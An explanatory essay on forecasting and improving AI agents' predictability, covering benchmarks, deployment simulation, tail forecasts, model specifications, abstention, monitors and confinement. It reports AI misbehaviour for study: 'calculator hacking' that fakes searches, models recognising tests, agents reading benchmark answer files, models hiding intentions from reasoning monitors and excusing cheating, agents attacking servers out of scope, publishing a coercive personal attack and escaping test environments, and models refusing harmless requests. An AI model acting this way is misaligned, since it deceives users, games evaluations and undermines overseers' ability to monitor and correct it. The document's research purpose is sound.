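The overall reliability score, which is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Across models released over 24 months, Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Those two are among the newest models in the study, so its results may not hold for models released later in 2026. The researchers also ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software,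 and a different set might change a model's scores.

Some regularities are useful even to someone who can't predict single cases. Newer models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund. The travel agency can therefore expect mistakes about money and have a person check the amounts, although it can't say which customer's refund will be wrong. (Courts make a similar distinction when they ask what a defendant should have foreseen.)

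### An agent's confidence in its own work

The agency would need fewer checks if the agent's stated confidence showed which results to check. Both calibration and discrimination matter here. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. If it reports 90% confidence on 100 requests and gets only 70 right, the gap is 20 percentage points and its calibration score is 0.80. Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as the share of success-failure pairs in which the success got the higher confidence, so guessing would score 0.5. An agent that reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the staff can't use its confidence to find the other 30%.

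The predictability score combines both properties and is 1 minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. The tracker's scores run from 0.43 to 0.84. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.75, and nine of the 15 models scored below that. For those models, the agency would have done better to ignore the stated confidence and assume even odds.

Scores at the top of the range also need careful interpretation, because a model's predictability score tends to rise with its accuracy even if its confidence is no more informative. An imaginary agent that always claims to be 90% sure would score 0.35 with an accuracy of 20.5% and 0.83 with an accuracy of 79.5%. Those are the accuracies of Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 on the airline tasks, where their real predictability scores were 0.38 and 0.84.

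The table compares three models on those tasks. Most of the figures come from the Princeton team's result pages, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The fourth column shows the score of a forecaster who knows only the model's average accuracy $p$ and states it every time, which is $1-p(1-p)$.

| Model | Accuracy | Predictability score | Score from stating the average | Discrimination |
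|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

Claude 3 Haiku's confidence was misleading, because it tended to be higher when the model failed than when it succeeded. GPT-5.5's confidence predicted its results about as well as its average accuracy did. Its discrimination of 0.72 is still an improvement, because the agency can use it to check the doubtful cases first. On GAIA, GPT-5.5's confidence was a somewhat better forecast than its average accuracy of 62.8%. Princeton's *Agent*, which lists its results on both benchmarks, gives it a predictability score of 0.80 on GAIA, while stating the average for every task would score 0.77. There were only 26 airline tasks, so small differences between the airline scores don't mean much.

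*New Paper*, a plain-language summary of an earlier version of the study, called predictability the weakest dimension and reported that on one benchmark most models did no better than chance at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. The final version reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse at it than older ones.

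Another limitation of these scores is that the models rated their confidence after finishing the task. That helps the agency decide which refunds to check, but by then the agent may have sent the money. To decide which requests to give the agent, the staff need a forecast made beforehand. Better methods exist, such as training a separate model to predict failures or reading the probabilities inside the model. The developer can use these methods, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that customers who reach a model through a company's standard interface usually can't.

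### What people expect

If the agent's own confidence is a poor guide, the staff might rely on their experience with it. Experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux suggested that people's forecasts are no better than answering "50%" every time. But in experiments by Schuff and colleagues with simple classifiers, people who felt they could predict the system did predict it somewhat better, though this feeling did not reflect important factors such as added randomness.

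They also review earlier work in which people judged whether a system was right, and its results are mixed. In a study of share-price prediction, explanations helped people estimate which of the program's outputs were correct. In a study of image recognition, people who saw implausible explanations underestimated the program's accuracy. None of these systems was an agent that could refund a ticket, so the studies provide only limited evidence for the travel agency.

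Its staff would probably learn more by testing the agent than by thinking about how it might behave. They could take 50 old requests whose correct handling they already know, run each one five times in a safe copy of the booking system, and note which kinds of request go wrong. This is a small version of what Rabanser and colleagues did, and it needs no access to the model's weights. But it takes time and some skill, and a customer who uses the agent once has neither the old requests nor a reason to collect them. Any forecast for that customer would have to come from one of the firms.

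### Forecasting from earlier conversations

Developers can forecast a model's training loss, roughly its average error in guessing the next piece of a text, before they train it. From around 2020, researchers found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add data and computing power, so developers could estimate a large model's loss by training much smaller models. These estimates helped them decide which models to train, but were of little use for predicting whether a model would deceive its users or invent a refund policy.

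*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team at OpenAI, reports on deployment simulation, a five-step method aimed at such behaviour.

1. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model. It cuts each one off after a message from the user, keeping everything before that point.
2. The new, unreleased model writes the next reply.
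3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, another model, with fixed instructions, counts how many replies show it. The share is the forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, the team runs the same count on real conversations with the new model and compares the result with the forecast.

The method depends on users' messages because real conversations reflect roughly the mix of prompts that people ordinarily send. Developers ordinarily test a model on prompts they have written or chosen as likely to cause trouble. Such tests can show that a model is capable of some bad behaviour, but not how often ordinary people will run into it.

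Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 to track 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. Their forecasts for three earlier models in the GPT-5 series were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered their hypotheses and scoring rules in advance and fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates. However, the predictions included a change they made to the software after the model's release.

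The most basic forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. When the real rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation got the direction right in 92% of cases. OpenAI's tests with prompts that had caused trouble before were right in 54%, little better than chance. Those tests also use real users' prompts, but not in the proportions found in actual use. They don't exist for the other categories of misbehaviour. Over all categories, the simulation was right in 84% of cases.

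The method did less well against a much simpler one, which assumes that each misbehaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had the smaller error in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error was no lower, so the team found no support for its hypothesis that simulation would be more accurate. Assuming no change works well when rates change little. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

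So the average is a poor guide to the method's value. A developer deciding whether to release a new model mostly wants to know what it will make worse, which the developer can't learn by assuming no change. But the simulation may add error for stable categories.

The method's largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Over 10 million replies, that would mean 3,520 cases instead of the predicted 170. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method as it stands.

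To find the cause of the large errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own release, so that changes in what people asked could not affect the result. Most of the large errors remained, so those came from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT. If the simulation had matched the real service perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect one difference in their software, which they have since removed. This is encouraging, but only forecasts for later models can show whether the fix works.

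The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a short record. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, is the only significant new kind that the team knows of in this period. An audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before the release. One success in retrospect, with a fairly common misbehaviour, is weak evidence that the audit would detect something rarer or better hidden.

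Even a correct forecast can go out of date quickly, so a developer can't assume that a rate measured in March will be the same in May. For the typical category of behaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed from that model to the next. This may be partly because OpenAI alters ChatGPT's standing instructions and users' habits change.

All of this evidence comes from one company's study of its own models. Outsiders can't repeat it exactly because they don't have the conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for OpenAI's recent data. In 64% of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better. An outside auditor can therefore already make a rough forecast without the developer's help,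 at least for OpenAI's chatbots. It is unknown whether the same public chats would work for another company's models.

### Agents that act

Agents are harder to test before release than chatbots. A chatbot's reply is just text, so a developer can generate a million replies and discard them. An agent's next step may depend on the state of a database or on another program's output. Testing an unreleased model on real systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. But if the test environment is unrealistic, the forecast may be wrong, as with calculator hacking.

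Williams and colleagues propose using another language model to simulate the outside tools an agent calls. When the agent looks up a file, the simulator generates a plausible response, using a copy of the original files, a record of the original session, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used the company's coding agent, Codex. A model judge then tried to identify the real session in pairs of one real and one simulated session. It mistook the simulation for the real session in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these resources, and in 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the sessions apart.

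The simulated rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions. That is an easier test than forecasting what a new model will do, since a new model may act in ways the old sessions don't cover. Forecasting would be harder still for the travel agency's developer, which probably can't copy the agency's booking system the way OpenAI can copy its own code.

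### Failures too rare to show up in tests

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. Nobody needs to forecast such a rare failure if it is a mildly rude reply, but if it is detailed help with a poison, once in 10 million may be far too often for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast such failures in 2025, which Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, describe and test. Instead of waiting for a failure, the evaluators measure how close each test prompt comes to causing one. They can calculate, for example, the probability $p$ that the model starts its reply with a forbidden word, even if it never does so in the test. They then convert the probability into a risk score,

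$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

which rises as the failure becomes more likely. The reason for this odd-looking scale is that the highest scores often form a nearly straight line on it, if one plots them against the logarithm of how rare they are. In symbols, if $S(\tau)$ is the share of prompts with a score above $\tau$, then

$$\log S(\tau)\approx a\tau+b$$

for the highest scores. The evaluators fit the line to the top few scores, often the top ten, and extend it to prompts much rarer than any they have tested.

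Suppose the evaluators try 10,000 prompts. One in 100 prompts scores above −2, one in 1,000 above −1, and one in 10,000 above 0. The share falls tenfold for each unit of score, so extending the line gives one in 100 million above a score of 4. The formula $p=\exp(-\exp(-\psi))$ converts the scores back into probabilities, giving $\exp(-1)\approx0.37$ at a score of 0 and $\exp(-0.018)\approx0.98$ at a score of 4.

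| Risk score | Share of prompts above it | Probability of the bad reply at that score |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.06% |
| −1 | 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 7% |
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) | 37% |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million (forecast) | 87% |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million (forecast) | 98% |

The worst prompt in the test would produce the bad reply about a third of the time. The worst of 100 million prompts is forecast to produce it almost every time. If users send 10 billion prompts, the developer should expect about 100 of that kind. This forecast is valuable because it requires only 10,000 tests and evaluators don't have to provoke the failure. The usual alternative is to seek out prompts that are likely to cause failures and then correct for their overrepresentation. It can be accurate, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

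The forecast relies on the line staying straight far beyond the tested prompts. If the real curve bends towards higher scores, the forecast will be too low. It also relies on the test containing the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. Suppose one user in a million has found a trick that gets round the model's training, but none of the 10,000 test prompts uses it. The line is then fitted only to prompts without the trick, so fitting it more carefully won't correct the forecast.

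The second assumption is especially hard to check, because the evaluators would have to know which kinds of prompt they had missed. Missing one also makes the forecast too low, which is the dangerous direction. With the usual settings, random noise tends to make the forecast too high, which makes the developer somewhat more cautious than necessary.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real prompts from WildChat that were marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would start its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompts was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

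The test covered only freely available models with up to 32 billion parameters, one collection of prompts and one kind of failure. Schwarzer and Niekum accept that the method is often accurate, and they propose training models to make its forecasts more accurate. But errors that all go in the same direction are worse than errors that go both ways, because they don't average out. A developer who uses such a forecast to argue that a model is safe should at least show that the method has worked before for similar prompts and a similar model.

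### Models that recognise tests

Every method so far relies on a model behaving in tests as it does with users. A model that can tell tests from real use may behave differently, for example by being careful only during tests.

Williams and colleagues examined whether GPT-5.2 can distinguish tests from real use. They gave a separate copy of the model complete records of its work and asked it to classify each one. For every group of ordinary tests, the copy answered "test" at least 98.9% of the time. It gave the same answer for only 5.4% of real conversations, many of which involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with homework. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

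This shows that the model can recognise tests when asked, but not that it does so unprompted or that it then behaves differently. The team therefore also searched the model's written reasoning. In tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or scoring it in 62% to 76% of these tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. The automated judges also concluded more often in these tests than in simulated deployments that such reasoning had affected the model's behaviour.

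The tests that developers use to find dangerous behaviour therefore seem to be the ones whose results they can trust least. It is hard to say how much the results are distorted, or in which direction. A model might behave better than it would with a real user because it detects signs of a test, or worse because it treats an artificial scenario as role-play.

This problem affects deployment simulation much less, because the prompts are real. On all three measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. This too is a single company's study of a single model. The measurements also rely on the model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intentions, which would make a clean result harder to interpret.

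A test can also fail because the agent finds the answers. When Rabanser and colleagues checked their software for GAIA, they found that some file paths contained the benchmark's name and that the agent could open a folder containing the correct answers. In many cases, agents had gone straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The team blocked these routes before publishing its final results. Users can't predict from a score obtained this way how the agent will handle their own questions, which have no answer file.

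### Using forecasts to decide on a release

A developer can build forecasts like these into a safety case, which is a structured argument, often based on tests, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The argument has to connect test results to the system's behaviour in use. Deployment simulation can do this for common misbehaviour. Catastrophes are rare, so for them the argument has to rely on methods like the tail forecast, or on reasons that don't depend on predicting the model. For example, a developer doesn't need to forecast what a model would do with laboratory equipment it can't access.

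For more ordinary harms, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they deploy an agent beyond a trial. These minimums should be higher when people supervise the agent less closely. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to a travel agent who reads every booking before confirming it, but may be unacceptable if it sends refunds itself.

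A release threshold is useful only if forecasts are accurate enough to compare with it. Suppose OpenAI had set a hypothetical limit for GPT-5.4 of fewer than 10 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies. The forecast was 1.7. The team found that its forecasts were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate, so a careful manager might have multiplied by 5, got 8.5 and approved the release. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Guarding against an error that large would have required a forecast below 0.5, and that requirement might have blocked a release over many misbehaviours that were in fact rare.

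The margin to require depends on the harm. Calculator hacking misleads users about where a number came from, and the developer can correct the problem after release. It seems reasonable to accept a forecast that might be wrong by a factor of 20 if someone checks the real rate soon after release. If a failure could kill people, that check comes too late, and a developer that can't rule out an error of that size has a strong reason to restrict the model's use.

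Forecasts also need renewing. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends a written "reliability case" that states what counts as a failure, under which conditions the claim holds and what evidence supports it. The evidence expires when the model, its tools or the documents it uses change. By that standard, the travel agency would have to repeat the affected tests when the developer updates the model and when the agency connects the agent to a new booking system.

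Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish their forecasts in the documents released with a new model, alongside the rates they later observe. Outsiders could then check how accurate a company's past forecasts were before relying on the next one. At present, a customer who reads that a model passed its safety tests usually can't tell whether the same tests predicted anything about the previous model.

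## Can developers make their systems more predictable?

Besides forecasting how a model will behave, a developer can change the model, or the software around it, to make its behaviour easier to anticipate. The methods range from long-established engineering practice to experiments on very small models, and each makes the system less useful, slower or more expensive.

Suppose a housing association lets its tenants request repairs through an AI assistant, which answers questions and books plumbers and electricians. The assistant runs on a language model that the association buys from a developer. The association wants to know what the assistant will do when a tenant reports smelling gas.

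### Training a model to a written specification

A behaviour specification is a published document in which a developer states how it wants its model to behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Such a document makes a model more predictable if readers can work out from it what the model should do, and if training then gets the model to do it. (Whether users can hold the company to the document is a separate question.)

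Anthropic first trained its model Claude on a constitution, a set of written principles, using a method called Constitutional AI. In the first phase, Anthropic says, the model learned to criticise and revise its own answers using the principles. The constitution now has a larger role. According to Anthropic's announcement of the current version, Claude uses it to generate training material for later models, including conversations where the constitution might matter, answers that comply with it and rankings of possible answers. OpenAI uses a related technique, deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written policies before it answers.

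The two companies differ on how much to settle by rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules that no customer or user can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can change. The housing association could change the assistant's tone, for example, but no instruction should get the assistant to help build a bomb. OpenAI argues that explicit policies make behaviour more predictable because a model works only from the current conversation, which rarely includes the user's full situation. A specific policy replaces many separate judgement calls, so similar prompts get similar treatment.

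Anthropic used to rely on short rules too. *Living constitutions* (2026), which compares the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution with the current one, traces the earlier rules to sources as varied as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The current version keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make weapons of mass destruction, and otherwise explains broad values. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and accepts that this comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability".

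A rule for the repairs assistant might be: "If a tenant mentions a gas leak, tell them to leave the building and ring the emergency line." Anyone can read a transcript and see whether the assistant followed this rule, and users have less room to argue the assistant out of it. But if a tenant writes that an engineer fixed her gas leak last week and asks who will pay for the carpet he ruined, an assistant following the rule would tell her to leave the building. If another tenant reports an eggy smell in the kitchen and asks for a visit on Thursday, the rule doesn't apply because he never mentions gas, although he may be in danger. An assistant with good judgement would handle both cases properly.

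Anthropic also favours judgement because it believes that training a model in even a narrow behaviour can change how the model behaves elsewhere. A model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where this does the person no good, might learn more generally to protect itself at the user's expense. If Anthropic is right, a rule could make a model more predictable in the cases the rule covers but less predictable elsewhere.

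Some evidence suggests that specific rules make models more predictable. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts an early experiment in which models trained on one general principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, behaved quite well, but more specific principles gave developers better control over particular behaviours. It is also easier to judge whether a model has followed a precise rule. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains models so that their stated rules and their behaviour match, observes that several AI "jurors" may reach different verdicts on a vague rule, such as being "a good and respectful model", but should agree about a precise one. The training improved this match even for principles and kinds of request that it had not covered.

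The companies are closer than the two documents suggest. OpenAI doesn't think that explicit rules can capture everything that matters, and Anthropic thinks that rules make most sense where errors are severe. Both points seem right for predictability too. Where a mistake could kill someone and people can describe the situation beforehand, a rule is worth having despite its awkward results. It is better to send the woman with the carpet outside than to leave the man with the smell indoors. Elsewhere, the outcomes that matter can still be predictable when the assistant uses judgement. If its judgement is good, the association can expect it never to tell a tenant with a gas leak to wait until Thursday, even though nobody can predict its wording.

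### Do models follow their specifications?

OpenAI has tested how often its own models comply with its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) used 596 short conversations that cover every part of the Model Spec dealing with text. Another model graded each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

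Compliance improved a good deal and then levelled off, with about one prompt in eight still going wrong. The share of real conversations that go wrong may differ, because the prompts don't reflect how often each situation arises or how much it matters. They are also everyday requests without tricks, and a determined user might get worse results. The older models had trained on earlier versions of the document, which probably lowered their scores somewhat. GPT-5 Thinking was both the grader and the model with the highest score. Researchers had checked the marking guides against human judgements, but an outside grader would be more reassuring.

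Some failures come from the document that specifies how a model should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models from four companies on more than 300,000 generated requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, an employee with a board meeting in half an hour asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely save 50% on IT costs. A model that obeys may mislead the board. The models' responses diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

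They then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using three other models as judges. In a random sample of these requests, the judges found a problem with all five answers 1.1% of the time. For the requests where the OpenAI models disagreed most, the figure was 5.1%. When five models trained to follow the same document all fail to comply with it, the document probably contradicts itself or is unclear. The judges also had trouble applying it consistently. Any two of them agreed in only about 70% of cases, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

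The requests were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI has since revised both its models and the document, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. In many cases, the models also gave very different answers that all passed, and this finding seems more lasting. The housing association could therefore buy a model that never breaks its specification and still not know which of several permitted answers its tenants will get.

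A specification built on judgement is probably harder to test. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports an attempt to turn Claude's constitution into separately scored criteria. One difficulty is that when a model agrees with a user, the transcript may not show whether it was flattering the user or had reached the same view.

Later training can also undo what a model learned from its specification. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a small open model a constitution of five rules, including rules to avoid harm and never to cheat in a test. They then trained it further, rewarding it for breaking those rules, and it learned to answer harmful requests disguised in a certain way and to cheat on programming tasks. The constitution slowed the model in learning to answer the disguised requests but didn't prevent it, and explaining the reasons for the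 rules made little difference.

That last result counts against Anthropic's view that explained rules generalise better. But the model was small, the rewards directly opposed the rules, and one set of reasons oddly justified avoiding harm by appealing to America's interest in leading the AI industry. Khursheed and colleagues also cite contrary evidence, including a study in which the effects of training on constitutional documents survived later safety training. The question is still open for large models. Developers can accidentally reward cheating, for example with a programming exercise whose tests are faulty, so in the meantime they should check compliance after the last stage of training, not only after the stage that taught the rules.

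Writing and testing a specification takes a lot of staff time. Dozens of people at OpenAI have contributed text to the Model Spec. A specification may also make a system less useful to its users, since Zhang and colleagues found that every model they studied refused some harmless requests.

### Training a model so that forecasts come true

Developers can forecast failures too rare to appear in a compliance test by extending a line through the highest risk scores, but this tail forecast can be badly wrong. Lowering every prompt's risk by the same factor makes a model safer without changing the shape of the curve, so the forecast may still be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself until the forecast fits.

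1. They take a large collection of prompts and split it at random into a small "fit set", which stands for the developer's test, and a large "deployment set", which stands for real use.
2. They draw the line through the highest risk scores in the fit set and extend it.
3. They compare the line with the highest scores in the deployment set. The squared errors become the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce.
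4. They adjust the model slightly to reduce the loss, split the prompts again and repeat.

In symbols, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{j} w_j\left(\hat Q(y_j)-Y^{(j)}\right)^2,$$

where $Y^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score in the deployment set, $\hat Q(y_j)$ is the forecast for a prompt of that rarity, and $w_j$ is a weight.

Suppose the line forecasts a highest score of 4 and the real one is 7. The error is −3, which adds 9 to the loss before weighting. Training can remove the error by lowering the real score to 4 or by raising scores in the fit set until the line forecasts 7. Both make the forecast accurate, but the second makes the model more dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum prevent this with a mask, which lets a prompt's score influence training only when the change would lower that score. In a trial that used no mask and kept the same split throughout, the squared error fell from 2.9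 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

With the mask, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60 in one setting and 14 in the other, which means the error itself fell by factors of roughly 8 and a little under 4. The worst risks also fell.

Both settings were highly artificial. In the first, a very small language model had to keep a password secret. About three prompts in 1,000 were optimised attacks, so the 44 prompts used to fit the forecast usually included none, while the 891 deployment prompts usually included at least one. In the second, a simulated agent walked across a small grid, and a few layouts in every 2,000 were full of traps. Schwarzer and Niekum designed the settings this way so that the original forecast would fail. Directly training the agent to do better on the grid reduced the forecast error by a factor of 15, about as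 much as the new method did, but the new method did better once the researchers added a simple correction to both forecasts.

Tests on real users' toxic prompts gave more modest results. The first attempts ruined the model's replies. A version that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. No model in the training experiments had more than 8 billion parameters, and the new prompts were all of kinds used in training. The method also requires a risk score for the failure in question, so it can't help with a failure nobody has thought of. For the developer, the main burden is scoring large numbers of prompts during training.

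### Confidence and handing over

A system can also be more predictable if it recognises the cases it is likely to get wrong and passes them to a person. This is called abstention. Suppose a wrong booking costs the housing association £60 for a wasted visit, and passing a request to a member of staff costs £6. If the assistant has a probability $c$ of being right, acting alone costs an average of $60(1-c)$ pounds in wasted visits. Handing over is cheaper when

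$$60(1-c)>6,\quad\text{that is, when } c<0.9.$$

The threshold works only if the assistant's confidence is well calibrated. If it reports 95% confidence when its real chance of being right is 80%, it will go ahead and waste £12 on average instead of the expected £3.

Training can encourage or discourage abstention. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and a handover earn nothing, a model does best by always guessing. If a wrong answer loses nine points instead, a guess with probability $c$ of being correct earns $c-9(1-c)=10c-9$ on average, which is positive only when $c$ is above 0.9. The developer can build the association's threshold into the scoring this way, though other customers may need a different one.

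Rabanser and colleagues think recent improvements in calibration suggest that developers have been aiming for it. But both calibration and discrimination got slightly worse on harder tasks, where users need them most. Weak discrimination creates unnecessary work for staff. Suppose an assistant would get 800 of 1,000 requests right, and it hands staff the 500 it is least confident about. If its confidence carries no information, it will get about 400 of the remaining 500 right, which is still 80%, so staff will have handled half the requests without making the assistant's answers any more reliable. If its failures were always the requests it was least confident about, handing over 200 would remove all the errors.

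*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* counts a system as succeeding when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and asks for human review. This is sensible for an individual case, but an overall score would need a limit on handovers, because an assistant that handed over every request would be rated perfectly reliable despite being useless. Tenants also wait longer when a person handles their request, which matters for urgent problems such as a leaking ceiling.

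### Removing randomness

Even with random sampling switched off, tiny arithmetic differences can change a model's answer. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001 and $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives 0.6. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests in the group can change the order of its additions. If two words are almost equally probable, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

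An operator can have the software add numbers in the same order however busy the server is, but this slows it somewhat. Switching off sampling may reduce accuracy, because some models work best with a little randomness.

Repeatability is useful because it lets an engineer replay a conversation in which an assistant booked the wrong plumber, and check whether a software fix has worked. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires deterministic execution for flight-critical software.

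But repeatable answers can still be hard to predict for someone who hasn't seen them. Suppose that, with sampling on, the assistant has a 70% chance of getting any question right. The best possible forecast then has an average Brier score of 0.21. Now suppose that, with sampling off, it always gets the same 70% of questions right and the other 30% wrong. Someone who has already tried a question can predict the result perfectly, but someone who knows only the average still scores 0.21. The uncertainty has changed from aleatoric to epistemic, which helps a developer who can test the exact question beforehand. That test doesn't help a tenant who phrases the question differently, because the model then receives a different input. Repeatability can even make an error worse, because every tenant who sends the same message gets the same wrong answer.

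### Watching for early signs

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A developer can have a second model, called a monitor, read this reasoning and raise an alarm before the first model acts. Khursheed and colleagues mention a recent case in which a monitor might have helped. When OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Khursheed and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which a monitor that read the reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only the actions.

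That study also found the method's main weakness, which is that a model trained to avoid the monitor's alarms learned to hide its intentions. Written reasoning is useful for prediction partly because training hasn't shaped it to look good, so developers have a reason not to base training rewards on it. Khursheed and colleagues left it out of the reward and describe doing so as recommended practice.

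Even without such pressure, the reasoning can mislead. After training that rewarded harmful answers, the models with a constitution produced reasoning that their rules didn't apply in 92% of such cases, compared with 34% for the model without one. In the programming tasks, monitors also caught a smaller share of their cheating. So training a model on rules may teach it to produce excuses when it later breaks them. This evidence comes from one small model under unusual training, but it suggests developers should test a specification and a monitor together. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds that written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the answer.

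Interpretability researchers look instead at the numbers inside the network. They can record these while the model succeeds and fails at known tasks, train a small program to tell success from failure, and run it while the model is in use. This method doesn't depend on what the model writes, but it requires access to the model's internals, which the housing association doesn't have. A program trained on known failures may also miss a new kind. Anthropic lists interpretability as one of several tools it uses alongside the constitution in case training fails.

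Monitoring also takes time and computing power. If the assistant has to wait for approval before each booking, every tenant waits too. If a monitor raises a false alarm once in 1,000 steps, staff at a service that takes 100,000 steps a day will have about 100 false alarms to investigate each day.

### Limiting what the system can do

Often the simplest way to make a system more predictable is to let it do less. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with six people at five companies that developed AI. The development lead of a healthcare company said that the team had removed functions to make its system more predictable, and had seen fewer unexplained results. The team had also narrowed its use of machine learning. Another interviewee's company used its system only in confined spaces. The interviews are few and predate today's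 language models, but they show that developers were already limiting their systems in these ways.

For agents, the equivalent is to restrict tools and permissions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, while giving it no more authority than an untrusted computer account. Separate software should enforce the limits so that the agent can't waive them. The repairs assistant might be able to book visits costing up to £200, for example, while the payment system rejects anything higher. The limit would then hold even if the model disobeyed its instructions.

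Restrictions can prevent behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of a volunteer-run software project after he rejected its contribution, to make him change his mind. Few people would have written a rule against this beforehand, but requiring approval for anything the agent published would have prevented it.

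Confinement can fail too. In recent security tests, agents have escaped from their test environments and affected real systems, so a developer has to test the barrier as well as the model. The main drawback, though, is that confinement makes a system less useful. If the assistant can't spend more than £200, a tenant whose boiler breaks on a Saturday night may have to wait for someone to approve the repair. The association can reduce this problem by restricting irreversible actions most. For example, it can let the assistant book a visit that staff can cancel in the morning, but require approval for a payment it can't recover.

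### Can a system merely look predictable?

Several of these methods can produce good results even when the system is unreliable or unsafe. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimise reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures, and that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. In the unmasked training run, the forecast improved because the model became riskier. If a monitor never raises an alarm, the model may be harmless or may have learned to conceal its plans.

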